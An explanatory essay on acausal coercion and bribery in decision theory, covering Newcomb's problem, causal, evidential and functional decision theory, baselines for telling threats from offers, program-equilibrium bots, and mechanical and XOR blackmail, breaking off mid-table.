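# Acausal coercion and bribery: influencing agents through their predicted responses

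## How a prediction can carry influence

Acausal influence occurs when one agent's behaviour depends on another agent's choice through prediction, simulation or similarity, without a signal or physical effect. An agent is anything that chooses, whether a person, a government or a computer program. In acausal coercion and bribery, one party resolves to harm or reward an agent according to what it predicts the agent will do, or what a simulated copy of the agent does. An agent that understands this arrangement may behave differently, even though nothing passes between the two at the time of choice. The subject belongs to decision theory, which studies how a single agent ought to choose, and to game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

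In a mild everyday case, a lender refuses a loan to a customer he expects to default. The predicted default keeps the customer from getting the money, although he has never defaulted on anything. Philosophers have argued for more than half a century about whether an agent should take such forecasts into account when it chooses, mostly by debating Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

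*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, meaning a party that reliably forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast, put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows this, and also knows that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time and has already left.

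Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. The agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box, so a CDT agent assigns the same probability p to the box being full whichever act it considers. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth that plus the visible $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, which is why CDT agents nearly always find the opaque box empty and get only $1,000.

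Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If it learned that it had taken one box, it should expect a 99 percent chance of $1,000,000, for an expected value of $990,000. If it learned that it had taken both boxes, it should expect a 99 percent chance of $1,000 and a 1 percent chance of $1,001,000, for an expected value of $11,000, so it takes one box.

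Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rule, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An FDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. It reasons that if the procedure yields "one box", the agent takes one box, and the predictor, which had a good model of the procedure, almost certainly filled it. If the procedure yields "two boxes", the predictor almost certainly left that box empty. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, so the FDT agent one-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who reads 7336 off one knows what the other will show. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. They concede that nobody has a general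 method for finding out which things depend on a decision procedure in this way, and regard this as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but they disagree about a case in which no one predicts anything. Imagine a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning and would be the same whatever the agent decided. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already notices the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from choosing to smoke, and so may as well smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's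 *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the same defence makes EDT agents take both of Newcomb's boxes and lose the $1,000,000.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

Suppose an agent and an exact copy of it are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own payoff. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
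|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A CDT agent holds the copy's behaviour fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each.

The EDT agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, so it compares a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1 and cooperates. The FDT agent also cooperates, because it recognizes that the same procedure is running in both rooms. Both copies will therefore make the same choice, and neither can exploit the other.

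Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same problem. The payoffs in the table support this. Defecting adds 1 to the defector's score whatever the other player does, just as taking the transparent box adds $1,000. Cooperating gives the other player 3, which corresponds to the $1 million. Each prisoner's choice plays the role of the prediction of the other's choice. Lewis himself would defect, however alike the two prisoners were, because he could not affect the other prisoner's choice.

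### Choosing a policy

So far the agent has chosen without seeing what the predictor did. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent knows what the predictor did before choosing. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether the agent means to keep it. Being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

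Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying. An EDT agent has no reason to pay either, since it already knows it is safe and paying would only be evidence that it will be $1,000 poorer. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves them in the desert.

An updateless agent instead looks for the best policy, a rule that fixes what it does in every situation it might observe, and judges each policy by the outcomes it would have expected before making its present observation. If the driver mispredicts payers and refusers equally often, a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. So the agent pays at the cash machine, even though it is already safe.

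FDT combines two separate ideas, choosing a policy and treating one's procedure as something that runs in several places. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) distinguish them in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, where they define updatelessness as leaving one's observations out of the expected-utility calculation. They point out that an updateless version of CDT would one-box even when both boxes are transparent and visibly full, because a policy can affect a forecast of that policy. It would still defect against a copy of itself, because changing its own policy has no physical effect on the copy's. To cooperate, the agent has to treat the copy's policy as a logical consequence of its own.

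Many people are reluctant to leave $1,000 in a box they can see into. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT and EDT agents would sign a binding promise to one-box if offered it early enough, and that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the full box. If the promise is worth signing, they argue, an agent should predictably act as though it had signed. This argument will persuade people who already judge choices by how well the chooser tends to fare. Others will object, correctly, that promising early and giving up the $1,000 later are different acts with different effects. The dispute matters more with blackmail, where an agent with a policy of refusing can lose much more than $1,000 if it is threatened anyway.

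### With a message, inside a simulation, and in silence

The hitchhiker receives a message, since the driver speaks to him, but the driver's forecast of his answer determines whether he gets the lift. A driver who wanted to save effort would not even stop for a man who looked unlikely to pay. A blackmailer who writes only to people he expects to give in works the same way. The victim reads an ordinary letter, and the acausal part is the letter's dependence on how the victim would respond to it. A CDT agent takes the letter as given and decides what to do next, while an updateless agent also considers which policies lead to receiving such letters.

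When a predictor simulates the agent, the agent's choice can influence the prediction causally. Lewis considered simulation the best example of a predictive process. The predictor builds a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the predicament and watches what it does. If the replica is good enough, an agent facing the boxes cannot tell whether it is the original or the replica. Suppose it assigns probability one half to each and wants the original to get rich. If it is the replica, one-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000 to the original's winnings. If it is the original, one-boxing forgoes $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is $500,000 − $500, or $499,500, and it comes entirely from ordinary causal effects, so even a CDT agent should take one box.

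That result depends on what the replica wants. A replica that cares only about itself, and expects the predictor to switch it off as soon as it has chosen, gains nothing from someone else receiving a million dollars. A selfish CDT agent that is unsure whether it is the original or the replica therefore goes back to two-boxing. Simulation uncertainty gives a simulator causal influence over a CDT agent only where the agent cares about something the simulated choice affects, so it does not turn CDT into one of its rivals.

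In the remaining arrangement, each side works out what the other will do and acts on the result, with no message and perhaps no simulation. John Leslie (1991) imagined a universe in two matching halves, where a man who wants a bird killed in the other half need only throw a stone in his own, because his double will throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing", which he considered not true causation but just as good for getting things done.

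Douglas Hofstadter's *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983) applies the same idea to a more awkward case. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, offering a billion dollars to anyone who claims it, provided that exactly one of them does. They may not confer. Hofstadter uses "superrationality" for the reasoning of agents who each assume that the others, being just as rational, will reach the same conclusion. Superrational players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the lottery nobody wins if they all claim or all hold back. The best common policy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and claim only if it lands on a chosen number, which produces exactly one claim about 38 percent of the time.

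Hofstadter's thinkers can rely on symmetry, but agents with different aims and minds have to model one another in more detail. If each agent's plan depends on a prediction of the other, the reasoning can become circular. Program equilibrium, a theory of programs that read each other's source code before they act, offers some ways to avoid this. Agents who never communicate also need reason to believe that the other exists and has thought about them.

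### What a predictor needs

Source code is the most direct basis for a forecast. MacDermott and colleagues observe that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code or the numerical weights that a trained model runs on. A predictor that has the code can run it, or prove what it will do without running it, much as a reader who knows that an agent follows CDT can derive two-boxing in a few lines. The case for trusting Nozick's predictor is weaker because it rests on a record of correct forecasts, many of them about people similar to the agent.

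Statistics of this kind may not influence every agent. If a predictor uses only age and profession, its forecast would be the same whatever the agent's decision procedure concluded, so an FDT agent has no more reason to one-box than to give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Statistics about people who reason as the agent does can give it a reason, because the same procedure helped to produce them. An EDT agent is easier to influence because it needs only a correlation that remains after it accounts for everything it already knows about itself.

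A prediction does not have to be very accurate to influence an agent. In the Lewis paper, the two ways of reckoning disagree once the predictor's reliability, as the agent estimates it and averaged over the two choices, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005, just above chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, r is 1/3 and the threshold rises to 2/3, so an EDT player should cooperate if it thinks its opponent will match its choice seven times in ten, but defect if it expects a match only six times in ten. A rough predictor can therefore move an agent when what the predictor controls is large compared with what the agent must give up, but it must be more accurate as the two amounts get closer. Lewis also allows the predictive process to run before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice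 cannot affect it.

### The causal theorist's reply

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the opaque box was already empty when they got to it. They took all the money that was there. He argued that a predictor who pays people for being predictably irrational will make irrational people rich, but that this is not a reason to be irrational.

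Someone who gives this reply can still accept that it pays to be a one-boxer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a version in which a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box. The disposition earns the million, but the act it leads to still throws away $1,000. On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards the disposition, which does not show that the act is rational.

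Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some problems are rigged. A predictor might enrich only those who pick the alphabetically first option because they follow a rule of doing so, and no one would conclude that the rule is wise. They say Newcomb's predictor is different because it pays anyone who will predictably take one box, however they reach that decision. The distinction is fair, but a two-boxer can still reply that the box was already full or empty before the agent chose.

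Lewis thought neither side could win this exchange. He tried to show that a predictor could impoverish evidential reasoners in the same way, and found that it could not. If the predictor announced that the million awaits whoever makes the evidentially irrational choice, that choice would become good news, and so evidentially rational. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor might knowingly reward what they consider irrational. Lewis called it a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* defends the same verdict. Others think the causal side can do better. Wells argues in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the taunt confuses doing well because of one's opportunities with doing well because of one's decisions. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe comes to hold that the mark of rationality is creating wealth over the long run,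 rather than having it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0 percent favoured two boxes and 31.2 percent favoured one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

The causal reply seems weaker for copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma than for Newcomb's boxes. No one in the Prisoner's Dilemma is rewarding irrationality, and two CDT agents end with 1 each only because of their own reasoning. A causal theorist can still correctly say that each would have received less by cooperating while the other defected.

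Influencing an agent through prediction depends on how the agent actually chooses, so it can work even while philosophers disagree about how the agent should choose. CDT agents can be influenced this way too. If a CDT agent is offered a commitment, an arrangement that makes it carry out a plan even when it would later prefer not to, it will bind itself to one-box, provided the predictor has yet to examine it. Once the predictor has made its forecast, the same agent sees no reason to bind itself and takes both boxes.

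## Telling threats from offers and bribes

The driver in the desert and a blackmailer both act on a prediction of how someone will respond. An agent that would pay the driver may still want to refuse the blackmailer, which requires a way to tell them apart. The usual method starts from a baseline, which is what the target would have received if the other party had not tried to influence it. A threat is a conditional plan to leave the target worse off than this baseline unless it complies, while an offer is a conditional plan to leave it better off if it does. A bribe is an offer that rewards an agent for acting against the interest of a third party or of its own group.

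Ravid and Raemon's *Blackmail / Extortion* defines blackmail as a threat to publish information and extortion as the wider practice of threatening people to get something from them. But decision theorists mostly use "blackmail" for both.

The distinction matters because refusal has opposite effects on threats and offers. In an example from *The Blackmail Equation*, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. Exposure would cost each of them 100, and payment would move 10 from her to him. If he expects her to pay, he can expect to gain 10 by threatening her. If he can tell that she will refuse, the threat would earn him nothing and carrying it out would cost him 100, so he has no reason to make it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, considered this a general weakness of threats, which are usually costly to carry out, so the threatener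 has to work to make them plausible.

Suppose a collector values an object at £1,000, and its owner, who values it at £9, asks £500. If the collector refuses every proposal, the owner keeps the object and the collector misses a gain of £500. A policy of refusal is useful against threats because it removes the reason to make them, but applying it to offers only loses gains.

### What normally happens

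Robert Nozick published his essay "Coercion" in 1969, the same year as his paper on Newcomb's problem. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work since then has followed him in explaining coercion by what happens to the victim, typically measured against a baseline. E-IR's *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* gives his main conditions for coercing someone into not doing an act. The coercer must knowingly threaten to do something if the person does the act, the threat must make the act substantially less attractive, and the coercer must intend that effect.

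These conditions already contain the word "threaten", so Nozick needed a separate test for threats. Under his test, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an act worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events.

*Coercive Offers* discusses Steiner's (1975) test, which compares the value to the target of complying (a), of refusing (b), and of what would have happened without the proposal (n).

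| Proposal | Condition | Example | a, b, n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | a > b = n | The owner asks £500 for the object | 500, 0, 0 |
| Threat | n > a > b | The baron demands 10 for his silence | −10, −100, 0 |
| "Throffer", a mixture | a > n > b | A gangster pays a shopkeeper 50 to hide stolen goods, and will burn 100 of stock if he won't | 50, −100, 0 |

*Coercive Offers* rejects the test because a proposal can be an offer even when refusing is better than complying. Someone who proposes to buy a good car for £1 is still making an offer, though a poor one. The test gets this case wrong because *a*, the payoff from complying, includes the loss of the car as well as the £1. A better test would count only what the proposer adds to each answer, which here is £1 for selling and nothing for keeping.

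Even with that repair, we still have to settle n. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose objection appears in the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), pointed out that the normal course of events is often unstable. When a merchant raises his prices, his customers are worse off than they normally would be, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative is a "subtraction baseline", which is the situation without the proposer's contribution. Without the merchant the customers have no goods, so his higher price is still an offer. Unfortunately, a public pharmacist who demands $50 for medicine that he is required to give out free is also making an offer by this baseline, because without him the patient gets no medicine either.

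### What ought to happen

The obvious objection is that the pharmacist owes the patient the medicine. Nozick allowed for this by using a moral baseline alongside the normal one. In his best-known case, a slave-owner beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer relative to what the owner normally does, but Nozick counted it as a threat because the owner ought not to beat anyone.

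In another case, a drug supplier tells an addict that he must now perform a disagreeable task, as well as pay the usual $20, to get his dose. The supplier has no duty to sell drugs, so Nozick used the normal course of events as the baseline here and again found a threat. His rule was to use whichever baseline the target would prefer. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* identifies this switching between baselines as the central issue. Nozick later set the baseline by prior rights alone, but *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that some defenders of a moral baseline would also consider overall utility.

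Two agents with different moral views can therefore disagree about whether a threat has taken place. An agent choosing a policy also needs to know whether refusal could prevent the harm, and the slave can't use the moral baseline to tell. If the owner would beat him every morning whatever he did, a slave who refuses the outrageous proposal on principle gets the beating and gains nothing. If the owner started the beatings to have something to bargain with, a policy of refusal might have prevented them. The proposal is classified the same way in both cases.

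### What the other party would do without influence

To tell those cases apart, the slave needs to know what the owner would do if he could not influence him. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge built a test on this comparison in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016). A threat is "contrived" if the threatened act would not have happened had nobody been able to make the threat. If the act would have happened anyway, telling the target about it is an uncontrived warning. He applies the test to a case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a threat to remove existing Medicaid funding from states that refused to expand the programme. Without the threat the funding would have continued, so the threat was contrived.

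The baron's threat is also contrived, since exposure hurts him and he would never publish for its own sake. Suppose instead that a newspaper has the letters and will print them because scandal sells. If the law forbade the editor to mention his plan to the countess, he would print them anyway. She is better off hearing about it and having the chance to buy him off, so his proposal is an offer to her, and a policy of refusing to deal would leave her worse off. Her payment may still wrong the readers, so from their side it looks like a bribe. Elhauge gives harm to third parties as the reason the law also forbids such agreements.

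Elhauge separates whether a threat is contrived from whether it is credible. If the baron signs a contract that forces him to publish, his threat becomes credible, but it is still contrived because he would not have signed if he couldn't use the contract against the countess. Where agents predict one another, the comparison has to remove every way the baron's plan could affect the countess's choice, including her own forecast of what he will do as well as any messages between them.

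A baron might try to cultivate a taste for exposing people, so that his threats turn into warnings. We can apply the test to the cultivation too, by asking whether he would have acquired the taste if it had given him no influence. The test also doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose photographers who work near discreet hotels survive because embarrassed couples buy their pictures, while other photographers go out of business. Even if none of the survivors chose his spot to threaten anybody, they too would have gone out of business if couples never paid, so a policy of refusing to pay would reduce the number of pictures.

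This baseline seems the most useful for an agent deciding what to refuse, because it tracks what happens when the influence fails. It is also the hardest to observe, because the target has to work out what the influencer would have done in a situation that never occurred, and the influencer often has a motive to mislead it.

### Armstrong's search for a definition

The researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted decision theories that resist blackmail but can still negotiate, and he hoped to define blackmail without relying on baselines. His *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013) started a long discussion of whether this is possible. Such a definition might require that the blackmailer's action is bad for him in itself, that he gains only because it pushes the target into doing something that benefits him, and that the target would prefer him to be unable to take it.

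The letters fit this definition, but so does much ordinary commerce. In Armstrong's example, the countess owns the left one of a pair of winged sandals, and the baron, who has no use for the right one, hurries to buy it so that he can resell it to her at a high price. She would rather he hadn't, since she could have bought it herself. In a variant, the baron already owns the sandal and arrives just in time to stop it from going to charity. Most people would call this sharp practice rather than blackmail.

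Richard Kennaway replied that the difference was simple, because a blackmailer removes the status quo as an option, a seller adds an option to it, and both parties know what the status quo was. Armstrong answered that people often disagree about the status quo, especially after long dealings with each other. A government can say that the police will protect those who pay their taxes, or that the police will smash the shops of those who don't. In Armstrong's view, the two statements can describe the same futures from different starting points.

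He tested the point further in *Semi open thread blackmail*. A manufacturer agrees to make a car for £100, and the contract does not mention colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, and the buyer, who much prefers black, never imagined that anyone would use green. The manufacturer then demands more money for a black car. Is the status quo a black car, a green car or just a car? Kennaway said that the contract carried a reasonable presumption of black, and that the manufacturer was breaking it. The no-influence baseline supports Kennaway without relying on the contract, because a manufacturer would only put £150 of paint on a £100 car in the hope of being paid not to.

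Oscar Cunningham suggested in the same discussion that a commitment is blackmail if it makes the target wish they had visibly committed to refusing beforehand. Armstrong objected that this covered every example he had come up with, including the sales. Cunningham then proposed that blackmail and trade are both problems of dividing a gain. If the baron destroys the letters, he saves M and the countess saves N, and the obvious division is for each to keep what they have saved. If he also demands money, he is asking for more than his obvious share.

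Another commenter, wedrifid, concluded that "blackmail" is what it feels like to decide to refuse in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. He said he was about two-thirds serious. Vladimir Nesov, who had earlier proposed that blackmail is simply the feeling that one shouldn't cooperate, found this version satisfactory. It may well be right as psychology. But if an agent calls something blackmail because it has already decided to refuse, it can't use the label to make that decision. It still needs an independent idea of a fair share or of what the other side would otherwise have done.

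### A seller, a hard bargainer and a created being

A baker who keeps bread behind the counter until someone pays is making an offer on almost any account. The no-influence baseline also classes this as an offer, but only if one removes the baker's influence early enough. If he could never sell bread, he would not have baked any. If he lost the power to sell only at closing time, he might give the last loaves away, and refusing to hand them over without payment would then count as a threat. The early comparison is the right one for judging policies, because a bakery whose customers refuse to pay will soon close.

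A hard bargainer's demand is more difficult to classify. Two agents can divide 100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't, and one announces that it will reject anything less than 80. The other gets 20 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Compared with never meeting the bargainer, 20 is a gain, so the announcement is an offer. But if neither side could make such announcements, they might have settled on 50 each, and compared with that the announcement is a threat. Armstrong and Kennaway disagreed about which comparison to use. Armstrong compared the target's position with a negotiation free of commitments, while Kennaway compared it with no negotiation at all.

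The announcement combines an offer to trade with a threat to wreck the trade unless the target gives up 30 of its share. In that discussion, Yudkowsky thought that when an even split is the obvious fair division, a rational agent should probably reject anything even slightly worse for it, although he admitted that nobody has a general account of fairness. He left open whether this is the same problem as blackmail.

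A target can deter unfair demands without refusing them every time. If it accepts a demand for 80 out of 100 only 60 percent of the time, the bargainer can expect 48 from making that demand, which is less than the 50 it would get by asking for half. The target still gets 12 on average from bargainers who demand 80 anyway. This only works if the bargainer can predict how often the target will accept. The two must also roughly agree on what is fair, because if each sincerely believes it deserves 60, both will think they are resisting extortion.

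The last case is a being created only to be rewarded or punished by a simulator, someone who runs agents in an artificial world. Such a being has no normal course of events, because it would not exist if the simulator did not want to influence someone. It is also far from clear how to compare being tormented with never having lived. Elhauge's test avoids this comparison because it depends on whether the act would have happened if it could influence nobody. The torment would not have happened, so it is a contrived threat. By the same reasoning, a reward on top of the being's ordinary life is an offer.

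It is less clear whether the simulator is making a threat or an offer if it gives the being a pleasant life and plans to switch it off for disobedience. The being stands to lose everything compared with a life that continues, but nothing compared with never having existed. And if the simulator creates only beings that it expects to obey, a being with a policy of refusal is never created. Whether that is a loss depends on whether coming into existence can benefit anyone, which game theory does not address. The baseline is clearer when the being cares about an original outside the simulation, because the original would have existed anyway.

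### TrollBot and PrudentBot

An agent can also be rewarded for how it treats someone else. Suppose programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section and can read each other's source code before they move. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. DefectBot always defects. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. The second condition lets PrudentBot exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. TrollBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program would cooperate with DefectBot. It doesn't check how the other program treats TrollBot.

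Any program must either cooperate with DefectBot or defect against it. For each choice, the table gives the highest score the program can get against each opponent.

| The program's treatment of DefectBot | Against DefectBot | Against TrollBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperates | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A program that defects against DefectBot can get at most 1 from TrollBot, while another program could get 4. If it cooperates with DefectBot instead, it can get at most 1 from PrudentBot, while another could get 3. Every program must do one or the other, so none is best against every opponent. The same problem arises without DefectBot, since a programmer can pick any feature of a program's behaviour and write an opponent that rewards the opposite.

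The better way to treat DefectBot depends on which opponents the program is likely to meet. Cooperating with DefectBot scores 3 more than defecting for each TrollBot, but 2 less for each PrudentBot and 1 less for each DefectBot. With one of each, both rows add up to 5.

Some people read TrollBot as DefectBot's patron rather than as pure mischief. On this reading, TrollBot gives up 1 so that another program gains 3, on condition that the program gives up 1 so that DefectBot gains 3. Governments similarly subsidise solar panels for the sake of people who neither sell nor buy them. PrudentBot and TrollBot then bid against each other over how a program treats DefectBot, and the program can collect from only one of them. Responding to such bids can leave everyone better off when all the options are permissible, as in the choice of a car, but it is often better to ignore them when an option is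 unsafe or wrong in itself.

The patron reading explains how TrollBot's cooperation could be payment for a service, but it fits TrollBot rather badly. TrollBot defects against DefectBot, because DefectBot would not cooperate with a copy of itself. A patron willing to spend 1 to have someone else give DefectBot 3 should also be willing to spend 1 to give DefectBot the 3 directly. TrollBot makes sense as a patron only if it cares about how others treat DefectBot and not about how well DefectBot does, and nothing in the payoffs suggests such a preference.

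TrollBot's code also doesn't show whether it is making an offer or a threat, because that depends on what its author would otherwise have written. If the alternative was a program that always defects, TrollBot's cooperation is a reward, but if it was one that always cooperates, TrollBot's defection is a punishment. Even as a reward, TrollBot's cooperation can be a bribe that harms PrudentBot. If a program that was cooperating with PrudentBot starts cooperating with DefectBot to get the reward, PrudentBot will defect against it. The program then does best to defect too, leaving PrudentBot with a score of 1 instead of 3.

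## Blackmailing an agent whose answer can be predicted

The baron's threat against the countess was weak because carrying it out would have hurt him as much as her. A blackmailer can avoid this weakness by setting up a machine to carry out the threat, with no way to stop it. The blackmailer then needs to be confident that the victim will pay, and can get that confidence from a good prediction of the victim's answer.

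### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it online, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once started, the program notifies the target by letter, and the only way to stop it is for the target to wire her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer always predicts correctly whether the target will pay. She wants the money but doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay.

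A CDT agent that receives the letter can't undo the launch of the program. Paying will cost it $1,000 and refusing will cost it $1,000,000, so it pays. An EDT agent also knows by now that the program is running. It expects to lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses, so it pays as well. The blackmailer can predict both responses, so she considers it safe to start the program against either agent.

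Both agents can see that they would have been better off as refusers. Before the blackmailer made her forecast, either would have paid for a device that forced it to refuse.

An FDT agent considers what would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure when the input is a blackmail letter. If the procedure outputs "pay", the blackmailer, who has a good model of it, starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If the procedure outputs "refuse", she never starts the program and the agent loses nothing. The procedure therefore outputs "refuse".

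| Policy on receiving a letter | Does she start the program? | Target's loss | Blackmailer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | No | $0 | $0 |

The $1,000,000 loss isn't in the table because neither policy leads to it when the predictor is perfect. CDT and EDT agents still pay to avoid it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the letter does affect what the FDT agent does, because the agent asks what its procedure should output given a letter, separately from what it should output without one. But it doesn't treat the letter's arrival as fixed when it compares possible outputs. The target learns from the letter only that the program is running, which it could work out without a letter if it could predict the blackmailer.

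Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used an earlier version of the case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An AI system trades stocks, and a researcher has a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. The researcher deploys it only if he is quite sure the AI will pay $100 million to deactivate it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an updateless version of CDT handles this correctly, because the AI's policy has a causal effect on the researcher's forecast.

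In a variant called "retro blackmail", the researcher has already copied the AI's original source code, and the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to deploy the virus. He knows about this chance, so he has to predict from the old code whether the AI will use it to become a refuser. A CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself, because it reasons that nothing it does now can change the old code or what the researcher infers from it. If the virus is coming anyway, the agent would rather be free to pay $100 million than be bound to lose $150 million. If it is certain that the researcher expects it to pay, it would even give up $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser.

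An agent that chooses a policy escapes retro blackmail only if it also treats the researcher's forecast as another run of its own procedure. It then expects the forecast to match its decision, so it rewrites itself and the researcher does not release the virus.

### The termite letter

EDT agents are vulnerable to another scheme that doesn't work on CDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would mean $1,000,000 of damage. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if he wrote to her asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she will not. He explains this rule in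 the letter. In this simplified version, he never makes mistakes.

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| Policy of refusing | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000 × t. A policy of paying adds $1,000 × (1 − t) to that cost and prevents no damage. If the chance of termites is 1 percent, the policy of paying costs an extra $990 on average.

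A homeowner who follows EDT still pays. Once she has the letter, only the top left and bottom right cells of the table are possible. She can be certain that the house is sound and she has lost only $1,000 if she pays, and that it has termites if she refuses. The first is much better news, so she pays. Lewis called this kind of behavior "managing the news". She has interpreted the letter correctly, but the house either had termites or didn't before the predictor wrote it, and paying doesn't change that.

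In the version that Soares and Fallenstein used, there is a 0.4 percent chance of a corporate scandal that would cost an AI investor $150 million, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million. The expected loss from the scandal is $600,000. An EDT agent's policy of paying adds $99.6 million to its expected loss without making the scandal any less likely.

Even complete knowledge of her own inclinations would not help the homeowner, though self-knowledge might help an EDT agent in the smoking case. The correlation here comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, so it remains however well she knows herself. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she pays even when she is sure she is going to pay. She can escape only by assigning a probability of exactly zero to paying, because then she cannot calculate what paying would be evidence of.

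She would do better to choose a policy before the letter comes. Learning then that she is a payer would give her no evidence about termites, because the predictor decides who gets letters but doesn't affect which houses have termites. An updateless EDT agent therefore compares the two rows of the table and refuses to pay.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose an agent who refuses gets the letter and so learns that she has termites. If she follows CDT, she thinks that paying would have left her with the letter, the termites and $1,000 less, which would mean that the infallible predictor had made a mistake. If she follows FDT, she thinks that the letter would never have come if she had been going to pay.

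"Blackmail" is a strange name for this scheme, because the predictor doesn't threaten to leave the homeowner worse off than she would be without him. He doesn't bring the termites and wouldn't remove them for any price. His letter even helps a refuser, who learns from it that she should call an exterminator. He makes his money from people who will pay for good news. Refusing him is an easier decision than refusing the mechanical blackmailer, because it costs nothing even after the letter arrives, while someone who refuses the mechanical blackmailer after receiving his letter will lose $1,000,000.

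### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

No refuser gets a letter from a mechanical blackmailer who never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that she is right with probability q about every target, whether a payer or a refuser. A payer receives the letter when she is right, and so has an expected loss of $1,000 × q. A refuser receives it when she is wrong, and has an expected loss of $1,000,000 × (1 − q). Refusing is the better policy only if

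1,000,000(1 − q) < 1,000q,

which means that q must be greater than 1000/1001, or about 99.9 percent. More generally, if the threatened damage is D and the demand is d, refusing is better when q is greater than D/(D + d). The threshold depends only on the ratio of damage to demand.

| Damage divided by demand | Accuracy above which refusing is better |
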